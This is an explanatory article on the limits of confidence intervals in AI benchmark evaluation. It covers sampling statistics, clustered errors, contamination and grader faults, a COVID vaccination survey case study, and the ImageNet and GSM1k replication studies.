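# The limits of confidence intervals in AI model evaluation

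## What a confidence interval on a benchmark score covers

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks for an AI model, with a rule for marking the answers. Developers run their models on benchmarks and publish the share of correct answers. Buyers, researchers and regulators use these scores to judge what a model can do and which of two models is better.

Some developers report a benchmark score with a confidence interval, such as 80% plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. The interval covers only the error that comes from using a limited number of questions, since another batch of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. It does not cover errors that would recur with every batch. For example, the model may have seen the questions in training, or the marking program may reject correct answers. Adding questions narrows the interval but does not remove these errors from the score.

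Intervals of any kind are still uncommon. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, and only 16.0% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### From answers to a score

An item is one question or task in the benchmark, together with the rule for marking an answer to it. The harness is the software that gives each item to the model, runs any tools the model calls, extracts the answer from the reply and passes it to the grader. The grader decides whether the answer is correct, and may be an answer key, a suite of software tests, another language model or a person. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares these options in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Code-based grading is fast and reproducible, but can reject a valid answer in an unexpected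 form. A language model can grade free text, but its verdicts vary and need to be calibrated against human ones. Human experts are the reference standard, but they are slow and expensive.

Suppose a bookkeeping software firm wants to know how often a model answers small businesses' tax questions correctly. Its staff draw 500 questions with numerical answers at random from a large stock of accountancy practice papers. The harness sends the model one question at a time and extracts the last figure from each reply. The grader gives 1 mark if that figure matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The model gets 400 right, so its average mark is 0.8, or 80%.

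### The standard error and the meaning of "95%"

A different draw of 500 questions would have been a little easier or a little harder. The standard error is the typical distance between a score and its average over repeated draws of the items. With p for the share of correct answers and n for the number of items, the usual estimate is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The variance of a single mark is p(1 − p), which is greatest when the model gets half the items right and zero when it gets all or none right. Averaging n independent marks divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error, in the units of the score. For the firm's test, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, or about 3.5 points, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Because the interval narrows with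 the square root of n, the firm would need 2,000 questions to halve it. With 50 questions, it would extend 11 points on each side.

The "95%" describes the procedure. If the firm repeatedly drew a new set of 500 questions from its stock of practice papers and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the model's average over the whole stock. Statisticians call this share the coverage. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, trace the definition to Jerzy Neyman, who stressed that coverage describes a long sequence of intervals and never a single one. The range from 76.5% to 83.5% either contains the average or does not. To claim a 95% probability that it does, the firm would need a Bayesian credible interval, which requires an assumption about how likely each value was before the test.

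Greenland and colleagues note that Neyman's guarantee holds only if the statistical model behind the interval is valid. That model includes every assumption about how people collected the data, analysed them and chose which results to report. A developer who tries five prompt wordings on the same items and publishes the best score violates those assumptions, even though the formula still gives 3.5 points.

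### Miller's framework: items as a sample

The bookkeeping firm drew its questions from a larger stock, but most benchmarks consist of all the questions that somebody wrote or collected. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes imagining that these questions are a random sample from an unseen, infinite superpopulation. The quantity of interest is the model's average score over that superpopulation. Standard survey statistics then apply, and the interval describes the skill behind the score.

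Language models add a complication, since many of them give different answers to the same question on different attempts. Miller therefore splits the mark on an item into the average the model would earn on that item over endless attempts, and a random remainder from the attempt it happened to make. The variance of the score splits in the same way:

variance of score = (variance between items + average variance within an item) / n

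Adding items shrinks both parts of the variance, while adding attempts per item shrinks only the part within items. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, so the variance between items is 1/12 and the average variance within an item is 1/6. Making two attempts per item instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, and making four cuts it by half. More attempts can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the variance between items remains. An analyst who treats ten attempts at each of 500 items as 5,000 separate items will usually report too narrow an interval.

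Miller also thinks evaluators should not lower the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to make the score more stable. In a true-or-false test where the model's chances of answering items correctly are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, a temperature of zero makes the model either certain to get an item right or certain to get it wrong. This removes the variance within items but triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4.

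The simple formula also needs items that are independent of one another, and many benchmarks break this rule by design. A reading test may have a dozen questions on one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which economists and other social scientists already use. It adds to the simple variance a term for every pair of items in the same group:

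clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

Here SE is the simple standard error, s̄ is the overall score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items i and j that share a group. If marks within a group rise and fall together, the sum is large and each group counts for little more than one item, but if they are unrelated, the sum is near zero and the result is close to the simple standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points with clustering and 0.44 without it, a ratio of about 3. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which poses the same arithmetic problems in several languages, and 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H.

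Comparing two models on the same items recovers some precision. The analyst can subtract one model's mark from the other's on each item and compute the standard error of the differences, which removes the variation from items that are hard for both. Suppose a second model scores 76% on the firm's 500 questions. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a lead of 4 points, plus or minus 5.1, which is compatible with no difference. If the two models' marks have a correlation of 0.5, the paired calculation gives 4 points, plus or minus 3.6, which excludes zero. That correlation is realistic. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks.

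Detecting a small difference between two models takes more questions than many benchmarks have. Under assumptions Miller calls reasonable, a test needs about 969 independent questions to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time.

### When the benchmark is small

Miller's intervals rest on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object that a lot of important benchmarks no longer have many items. Hard items are expensive to write, and specialist tests have become short. The paper cites MLE-bench, which has 75 machine-learning competitions, and the AIME mathematics exam, which has 15 problems. FrontierMath has around 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

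The formula fails most plainly for scores at or near 0% or 100%. A model that would succeed on 95% of the superpopulation will get every item right in about 36% of random draws of 20 items. In those draws, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval has zero width at 100% and misses the true value of 95%. When a score is close to 0% or 100%, the interval can also extend past that limit.

Bowyer and colleagues used simulations, where the true accuracy is known, to check how often this matters. They drew 100 true accuracies, evenly distributed between 0 and 1, and generated 200 data sets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. At 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should have. The shortfall was larger at smaller sizes. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that resamples the observed marks, also did badly.

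The problem is easy to fix for a single model on independent items. The Wilson interval, an older formula, stayed close to its stated coverage at every size, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by assuming all accuracies are equally likely. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 100%. Clustered items are harder to handle, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage across sizes.

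The critique overturns less of Miller's advice than its title suggests. Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual formula for benchmarks with thousands. On the firm's 500 questions, Wilson's interval runs from 76.3% to 83.3%, about a fifth of a percentage point lower than the usual formula gives. The critique matters for tests with a few dozen questions and for the small subcategories into which developers often split larger tests.

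### The fixed items or the wider set

An 80% score can be an estimate of two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), centers on the distinction between benchmark accuracy (the model's performance on the fixed items) and generalized accuracy (its performance on all potential items similar to them). The best estimates of the two are often nearly the same, but their confidence intervals differ because only the interval for generalized accuracy has to account for the chance selection of items. Repeating a test on fixed items uses the same items, so only the randomness in the model's answers can change the score.

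*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme case in which a model always solves half the problems in a benchmark and never solves the other half. Every rerun gives exactly 50%, so the score on these fixed problems has no sampling error. A fresh set of problems could still produce a different score, because it could contain more or fewer problems that the model can solve.

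Real benchmarks can come close to this. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored 59.6%, the 95% interval was 4.1 points wide for the fixed problems and 18.2 points wide for new problems of the same kind. Pooling all 495 attempts as if they were separate items gave an interval 8.6 points wide, which is too wide for the fixed problems and too narrow for new ones. In simulations modelled on three of the systems, Zhou and colleagues applied the fixed-problem interval to new problems and found that it contained the right value between 12% and 48% of the time, against a nominal 95%. These figures come from one benchmark at a low sampling temperature, and a more variable model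 would show a smaller gap between the two intervals.

The NIST work covers 22 models and three benchmarks. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A reader who sees only "significantly better" therefore cannot tell which accuracy the developer means. The simple formula from earlier gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues also fit a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates an ability for each system and a difficulty for each question. It gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions about how difficulty varies.

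NIST leaves the choice of target to the evaluator. An auditor who must report on a fixed bank of items wants benchmark accuracy. Nearly everyone else wants to know how a model performs beyond a particular set of 500 questions, so they should use generalized accuracy and accept its wider interval.

The interval depends on the assumption that the benchmark's items were drawn at random. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that were easy to get. They give the example of a benchmark built from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score does not predict how a model will handle numbers that are harder to work with. The interval on that score covers only questions that the same sort of examiner would write.

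### From the score to a claim about ability

If the firm uses the right formula and samples the questions fairly, it can estimate the average mark its own harness and grader would give the model on more questions from the practice papers. But the firm wanted to know how often the model would give customers correct advice. For that, it must also assume that the test questions are new to the model, that they resemble the ones customers will ask, that the mark tracks the outcome the firm cares about, and that the marking is correct.

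If any of these fails, the score has a systematic error, meaning that its long-run average differs from the quantity of interest. Adding items does not reduce this error. The standard error does not include it either, so the interval is no wider, but its coverage of the true value can fall far below 95%. Good practice guides now list such faults alongside the statistics. For example, NAAIMES, a network of nine governments and the European Union, tells evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to report standard errors or intervals and to check whether the test measures the intended ability, whether the model has trained on its contents and whether the software works.

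*Contamination* means that a model's training data contains test items, their answers or close variants. Suppose 100 of the firm's 500 questions had been on a public website with their answers, and the model had memorised them. It gets all 100 right, along with 300 of the other 400, and so scores 80%. Its accuracy on questions it has not seen is 75%, which lies outside the interval of 76.5% to 83.5%. A new draw from the same papers would contain about the same share of leaked questions and give about the same score.

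A model with a legitimate test score can also do worse in use because the inputs differ from those in the test, which is called *distribution shift*. The practice papers state every fact the answer needs in full sentences, but the firm's customers type half a sentence on a phone and leave out whether they are registered for sales tax. If the model answers 65% of those messages correctly, the 80% score was accurate for examination questions but 15 percentage points too high for the firm's work.

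*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In psychology, a "construct" is a quantity, such as intelligence, that nobody can measure directly. If each practice question quotes the tax rule that applies, a model could answer correctly by arithmetic alone, while the firm reads the score as knowledge of tax law. Either way, the score is a proxy metric, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the outcome people care about. Here, the number of correct figures stands in for whether the tax office accepts customers' returns.

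The last assumption is that the test software and the marking work correctly. A *harness error* is a fault in either one that raises or lowers the score without any change in what the model can do. Suppose the answer key holds "1200" and the grader rejects "1,200". If the grader rejects 30 correct answers because of their commas, the model actually got 430 questions right, or 86%, and the interval again misses the true figure. Running another 500 questions through the same program would wrongly reject about the same share of correct answers.

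## A very large survey that was precise and wrong

Evaluators seldom know the true figure behind a benchmark score, so they seldom find out whether their interval missed it. Opinion surveys use the same interval formulas, but their true figures sometimes become known later. In 2021, researchers could check three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States against counts of first doses that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected from the states.

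### Three surveys and an official count

Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group and Facebook ran the largest of the three surveys, which about 250,000 adults answered each week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 respondents every two weeks. A poll by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos had about 1,000 per wave.

*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared all three surveys with the CDC's figures. By mid-May 2021, the Delphi-Facebook estimate was too high by 17 percentage points, Household Pulse by 14 and Axios-Ipsos by 4.2. The CDC's count is imperfect because some states report doses late. If it was off by 5% in either direction, the Delphi-Facebook error would be between 14 and 20 points.

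The Delphi-Facebook confidence intervals are too small to see on the paper's graph. Weighting the answers by age and gender increased the variance by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5, but with 250,000 responses the 95% interval extended only about 0.2 points on each side of the estimate. The error in May was roughly 80 times that distance. The Axios-Ipsos interval extended a little over 3 points on each side and contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

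Much of the difference came from how the surveys found their respondents. Delphi-Facebook could reach only active Facebook users. Even after weighting, it underrepresented people without a college degree, who had lower vaccination rates, by nearly 20 percentage points. But education cannot be the whole explanation, because Household Pulse weighted by education and race and was still more than 10 points too high. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and lent tablets to people without internet access. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave from March using only Delphi-Facebook's weighting variables, the estimate was 2 points too high, while Delphi-Facebook's was 11 points too high in the same period.

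Small surveys can have this kind of error too. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them missed the CDC figure. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys with official vaccination rates for people aged 18 to 59. The error was statistically significant in 29 of them, and the median error across all 34 was 9.8 points.

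### Meng's identity

Bradley and colleagues analysed the errors with an identity from Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. If f is the share of the population that answers the survey, then

survey average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The last factor, σ, is the standard deviation of the answer across the population. For a yes-or-no question it is √(p(1 − p)), where p is now the true share of yes answers. The same formula applies to a benchmark mark of 0 or 1. If everyone had the same answer, σ would be zero and a single respondent would be enough.

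The middle factor depends on how much of the population is missing from the data. It is zero when everybody answers and about 32 when one person in 1,000 does.

ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. If vaccinated people are more likely to respond, ρ is positive and the survey overestimates vaccination. Random sampling keeps the typical size of ρ near 1/√N, where N is the population size. For 250 million adults, that is about 0.00006.

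A correlation that looks negligible can still produce a large error. Suppose that half of 250 million adults have had a first dose, and that 1.25 in every 1,000 vaccinated adults answer a survey but only 0.75 in every 1,000 unvaccinated adults do. The survey then has 250,000 respondents, of whom 156,250 have had a dose, so its estimate is 62.5% when the true figure is 50%. Here ρ is only 0.0079, but the identity multiplies it by 31.6 and by 0.5, which gives the 12.5-point error. The real figures were similar. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) puts the median ρ for Delphi-Facebook between February and May 2021 at 0.0079 and its median error at 12.8 points.

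Doubling both response rates in this example would bring in 500,000 people and leave the estimate at 62.5%. In the identity, the middle factor would fall, but ρ would rise to about 0.011 and cancel the gain. More data of the same kind would help only as the survey approached a complete count.

The effective sample size expresses the same loss in people. It is the size of a simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error, and it is approximately

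effective sample size = f / ((1 − f) × ρ²)

The effective sample size in the example is 16. A random sample of 16 adults has a standard error of 12.5 points, the same as the error of the survey of 250,000. For the real survey, Bradley and colleagues calculated an effective sample size of less than 10 in April 2021.

The identity also implies that, for a given ρ, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the population. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) checked this on a 60,000-person poll for the 2024 US presidential election, which underestimated Donald Trump's vote. California's 4,035 respondents had an effective sample size of 13, while Wyoming's 88 respondents had an effective sample size of 17. Some of this error came from including people who did not vote. But even among confirmed voters, the estimates for the smallest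 states tended to fall within the usual intervals, while those for the largest states were off by more than 10 standard errors.

Calculating ρ requires an outside figure, such as an election result or a count of doses, because the survey data contain only people who answered. When the current figure isn't available, an earlier one can sometimes substitute. Chooi corrected the 2024 state estimates with the average ρ from 2016, which reduced their typical error for Trump from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because the survey had a similar fault in both years, and a change in its recruitment could have made the correction inaccurate.

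### How coverage falls as a test grows

The same arithmetic applies to a benchmark with a systematic error. Suppose that its scores centre on a figure b above the truth and vary around that centre in a bell curve with standard error s. The evaluator publishes the score plus or minus 1.96s. This interval contains the true figure only if the score lies within 1.96s of the truth, so the score's random deviation from its own centre must fall between −1.96s − b and 1.96s − b. Dividing these limits by s expresses them in standard errors. With Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, the result is

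coverage = Φ(1.96 − b/s) − Φ(−1.96 − b/s)

Coverage is 95% when b is zero, 92% when b is half a standard error, 83% when b is one standard error, and 50% when b equals the interval's half-width of 1.96 standard errors. Adding items shrinks s but not b, so a fault too small to matter on a short test can push coverage far below 95% on a long one.

The bookkeeping firm's contaminated test, for example, has scores that centre on 80% when the model's accuracy on unseen questions is 75%, so b is 5 points. The table shows the effect at different test lengths, assuming independent items. The last column gives the benchmark's effective sample size, meaning the number of fault-free items that would have the same mean squared error.

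| Items | Interval extends on each side | b/s | Coverage of the true 75% | Equivalent fault-free items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.1 points | 0.9 | 86% | 33 |
| 100 | 7.8 points | 1.25 | 76% | 46 |
| 500 | 3.5 points | 2.8 | 20% | 66 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 4.0 | 2.3% | 70 |
| 2,000 | 1.8 points | 5.6 | 0.01% | 73 |

The longest test gives the best estimate, with a typical error of 5.1 points compared with 6.4 for 100 items. But almost all of the improvement comes early, and even an unlimited number of such items would give an estimate only as accurate as one from 75 fault-free items. The published interval, however, shrinks from 7.8 points on each side for 100 items to 1.8 for the longest test. A reader who treats that interval as the whole uncertainty would be better off with the 100-item test, whose interval contains the true value about three times in four.

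### The reply from the survey's designers

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defended the survey against an early version of the Bradley analysis. Both belonged to the Delphi Group, which had designed the survey. They agreed that it overestimated vaccination, but argued that Bradley and colleagues had judged it by a purpose it was not built for. The group wanted to detect sudden rises in COVID symptoms within days in each major city or county, which required tens of thousands of responses a day. A stable error does little harm to such a system, because a sudden rise in symptoms still shows up in the estimates. Bradley and colleagues countered that the Delphi Group had also published estimates of the vaccination rate itself.

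Reinhart and Tibshirani showed that the effective sample size depends on the question. The early version of the analysis had put it at 20, but a sample of 20 people cannot rank 50 states by vaccination rate, and the survey ranked them fairly well. In simulations, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to match the survey's ranking on March 27, one of its worst dates, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. Even the larger samples were far smaller than the 250,000 people who answered the survey each week.

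Reinhart and Tibshirani also objected to ρ as a measure of data quality. Bradley and colleagues found that it rose during the spring, which looks as if the survey was getting worse. Reinhart and Tibshirani built a simple model in which each person's chance of answering stays the same. Half of adults belong to a keener group, which gets vaccinated at twice the rate of the other half and answers surveys four times as often, so it supplies 80% of the respondents. When 20% of the keener group have had a dose, the national rate is 15% and the survey estimate is 18%. At 80%, the national rate is 60% and the survey estimate is 72%. The error still grows from 3 points to 12.

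Their most basic objection is that the identity assumes truthful answers. If an intimidating interviewer makes everyone in a random sample claim to be vaccinated, the calculation gives a large ρ even though the sampling was perfect. Now suppose that half the population has had a dose, only vaccinated people respond, and half of them misread the question and say no. The survey correctly reports 50%, and ρ is near zero despite two serious faults. Truthfulness could matter for the real surveys because their questions differed. Delphi-Facebook asked people whether they had been vaccinated, while Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had, with "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one of the answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani speculate that unvaccinated people found the second question easier to answer honestly, but they had no experiment to test this.

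Bradley and colleagues accept in their published paper that ρ can rise without any change in who responds, and that their calculated ρ includes errors from question wording. Both points weaken the case that sampling caused the 17-point error. But the interval is equally wrong whether the extra 17 points came from an unrepresentative sample or from untrue answers.

### Does tracking changes avoid the error?

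Yang and colleagues tested the claim that the survey was better at measuring changes than levels. Between February and May 2021, its median error was 0.7 points for the week-to-week change in US vaccination and 12.8 points for the level. The effective sample size was 10,113 for the change and 15 for the level. They found the same pattern in India, where a version of the survey with about 25,000 responses a week had a median error of 0.3 points for the weekly change and 39 points for the level.

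This is good evidence for the designers' case, but an error of 0.7 points is small only compared with the error in the level. US vaccination was rising by about 3.5 points a week, so the survey was typically wrong by about a fifth of the change it was measuring. The errors also accumulated, and over the whole period the survey's estimate rose 56 points, from 21% to 77%, while the CDC figure rose 46 points, from 16% to 62%. The survey exaggerated the rise by about a fifth, as in Reinhart and Tibshirani's model, where real growth of 45 points appears as 54.

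Subtracting one estimate from another removes an error that is the same in both, but only part of an error that grows with the quantity being measured. The survey was therefore useful for showing that vaccination had sped up in a given week, but much less useful for measuring progress since the winter. Developers rely on the same subtraction when they track successive models on one benchmark. Two models can share enough of an error for much of it to cancel, but the method fails if, for example, each new model has seen more of the test items than the last.

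### From people to test items

The coverage formula applies to benchmarks unchanged, because it needs only a systematic error and a standard error. Meng's identity doesn't apply, because it requires a finite population and the superpopulation that Miller imagines behind a benchmark is infinite. The share f is then zero for a test of any length, so the middle factor is infinite and the identity gives no answer. A survey that reached every adult would have no sampling error, but a benchmark can't include every possible question, because its author can always write another.

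Meng derives the identity from a covariance, and a version of that step works without a population size. Each kind of question gets a weight equal to its share of the benchmark divided by its share of real use. The systematic error from the choice of questions is then the covariance, across real use, between this weight and the model's average mark. Suppose half of the bookkeeping firm's customers state all the facts and half leave some out. If the model gets 85% of the complete questions right and 65% of the incomplete ones, its accuracy for customers is 75%. If complete questions make up three quarters of the test, they have a weight of 1.5 and the incomplete ones 0.5. The covariance is 5 points, so the test scores centre on 80%.

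This version covers only distribution shift. Memorised answers and faulty marking are like the intimidating interviewer, because they make the recorded mark itself misleading. Reinhart and Tibshirani's objection to a single measure of quality therefore also applies to benchmarks. An evaluator who knew only that a score was 5 points too high could not tell whether to collect different questions, replace leaked ones or repair the grader. Two faults in opposite directions could even cancel out and make a score right by accident, as in the example of the vaccinated people who misread the survey question.

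The CDC's count revealed the total error in the vaccination surveys without any extra work by the people who ran them. For a benchmark, somebody usually has to produce an outside figure for comparison by writing new questions, collecting real requests or checking the marking by hand. Each of these checks can miss errors that the others would find. For instance, new questions in the same style can reveal memorised answers, but not a poor match between the benchmark and what customers ask.

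## Tests rebuilt from scratch: ImageNet and grade-school arithmetic

A researcher who suspects that a benchmark score is too high can rebuild the benchmark by following the original procedure to make new items, then run the same models on both sets and compare the scores. A model that has memorised the old items should do worse on the new ones. Two well-known studies used this design, one on photographs in 2019 and one on arithmetic problems in 2024. The models they tested are now old, and a reanalysis has since explained much of the first study's result differently.

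Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the drop from the old score to the new one into three parts:

drop = (old score − A) + (A − B) + (B − new score)

Here A is the model's average score over all items the original recipe could have produced, and B is its average score over all items the repeated recipe could produce. The first part combines the old test's sampling error with any gain from adapting the model to that test's items. The middle part is zero only if the two recipes produce equally hard items. The last part is the new test's sampling error, which the new test's confidence interval covers.

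A drop much larger than the intervals therefore rules out chance, but it has two other possible causes. If the bookkeeping firm paid accountants to write 500 new questions and the model's score fell from 80% to 75%, the old questions might have leaked, or the accountants might have written slightly harder ones.

### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes such as "goldfish" or "throne". For almost a decade, researchers compared image classifiers on the same test photographs and often adjusted their models to score higher on them. Recht and colleagues wanted to know whether the models had become fitted to those photographs. They collected 10,000 new ones, ten for each class, from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the originals. They kept to a similar range of upload dates and reused the original instructions for the online workers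 who checked the labels.

The models' accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the old test had scored 82.9%, with a 95% interval from 82.5% to 83.2%, and it scored 72.2% on the new one. That drop is about 30 times the original score's margin of error. Because the new test has 10,000 photographs, the new score's 95% margin of error is at most 1 point, and even a 99.99% margin would be at most 2 points.

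The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new test. The top model fell to third, the fourth rose to first, and AlexNet, an early neural network, stayed in 64th place. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If years of adjustment had caused the drop, the most recent models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most chances to fit the old photographs. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that adaptation was an unlikely cause. They acknowledged that their comparison could not detect adaptation that raised every model's score by the same amount.

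The paper uses a simple model to show how harder photographs can lower every score without changing the classifiers' ranking. Each classifier has a skill and each photograph a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the bell-curve function from the coverage formula. If the difficulties follow a bell curve and all rise equally, Φ⁻¹(score) falls by the same amount for every classifier. The best classifier's fall from 82.9% to 72.2% is a shift of 0.36. The same shift would take AlexNet from 56.5% to 42.2%, close to its actual new score of 44.0%.

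Small choices in building the test sets mattered a great deal. Recht and colleagues built three of them from the same pool of candidate photographs. The workers saw grids of 48 candidates and selected those that showed the named class. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it, and the original test photographs averaged 0.71.

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
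|---|---|---|
| Match the originals' selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take any with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take those with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs, and a score on any of them has a confidence interval of about ±1 point. Depending on which of these rules it followed, a team acting in good faith could have published a large drop, a small drop or a gain, each with the same apparent precision.

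### Why the matched photographs were harder

The main result, a drop of almost 12 points, came from the set built to match the original photographs' selection frequencies. Its average frequency was slightly higher than the originals', so the new photographs seemed no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching had not worked.

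About ten workers judged each photograph, so its measured selection frequency was only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would select it. The errors were random, but they affected the two groups of photographs differently. The original ImageNet photographs had already passed a quality filter, while the new candidates came straight from Flickr searches and included many poor matches. If eight of ten workers selected a Flickr candidate, it was quite likely to be a mediocre photograph that they had overrated. An ImageNet photograph with the same result was more likely to be a good one that had been underrated. Matching photographs by measured frequency therefore tended to pair a clearer ImageNet photograph with a less clear Flickr one.

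Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins. One pile contains rigged coins that always land heads, and the other contains fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, which happens to about one in 1,000. The kept coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will land heads only half the time from then on, so only new flips can reveal the difference.

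A simplified version of the selection process has an exact solution. Suppose the true frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the Flickr pool and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet. With n workers per photograph, the matched set is then a mixture of the two:

share distributed like ImageNet = n / (n + α + β)

The rest of the set is distributed like the unfiltered pool. If α and β are both 2, then with ten workers 71% of the set is distributed like ImageNet and 29% like the pool. With 40 workers, the ImageNet share rises to 91%, but no finite number of workers brings it to 100%.

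To check the real photographs, Engstrom and colleagues mixed the old and new ones together and had 40 workers judge each. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, compared with 71% and 73% earlier. Better-qualified workers probably account for the rise in both figures, but not for the reversed order, because nobody told them which photographs were new. Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the matching on the 2019 data with five workers per photograph instead of ten. The drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as their explanation predicts.

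They then estimated how far the models would have dropped on properly matched photographs. Reweighting the new photographs by the 40-worker frequencies reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. These frequencies still contained some noise, so some bias remained. A jackknife correction, which estimates the bias by recomputing the result with one worker left out at a time, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

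About 8 of the original 11.7 points therefore came from the way the researchers selected the new photographs. The 1-point interval on the new test was correct for photographs chosen that way, but far too narrow to cover accuracy on photographs as clear as the originals. A replication can have its own systematic error.

The correction also weakened part of the case against adaptation. After the correction, each extra point on the old test went with 1.01 points on the new one, plus or minus 0.09, so the better models' lead no longer clearly grew on the new photographs. The remaining 3.6 points could come from adaptation or from further differences in selection. For example, two groups of workers, several years apart, had approved the original photographs, while only the later group had approved the new ones. Even if adaptation explained all 3.6 points, the resulting error would be a third of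 the size first suggested, though still about ten times the margin of error on the best model's original score.

### Grade-school arithmetic

Language models made the question more pressing, because developers train them on internet text that includes benchmarks. In 2021, OpenAI published GSM8k, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems with answers. By June 2024, developers had reported scores above 95% on it for the best models. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built a private counterpart, GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, paid its annotators about $180,000 to write and check the problems.

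Each writer saw three GSM8k problems with a given number of arithmetic steps and wrote a new problem with the same number of steps. The mix of step counts followed an estimate of the mix in GSM8k. The company banned the writers from using language models. Another person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. This check and a final quality audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The team then removed 170 more so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8k, since language models have more trouble with large numbers.

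The team also tested whether the new problems were equally hard:

- Nineteen people looked at groups of four old problems and one new one, and picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes.
- Two language models trained only on data from before 2021 did about equally well on both sets.

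None of these checks could detect a small difference in difficulty. Two sets can look alike without being equally hard, and 14 people are too few to rule out a difference of several percent. The largest GPT-2 model, an early system, solved less than 1% of either set, so it had almost no room to do worse on the new one. The main results are more reassuring, because several strong models did at least as well on the new problems as on the old, which would be surprising if the new ones were much harder.

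The table shows some of the results. The confidence intervals for the change treat the 1,319 test problems in GSM8k and the 1,205 in GSM1k as independent samples.

| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Change in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 ± 3.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (based on Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 ± 3.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 ± 3.5 |
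| Phi-3-medium-128k | 86.9% | 82.5% | −4.4 ± 2.8 |
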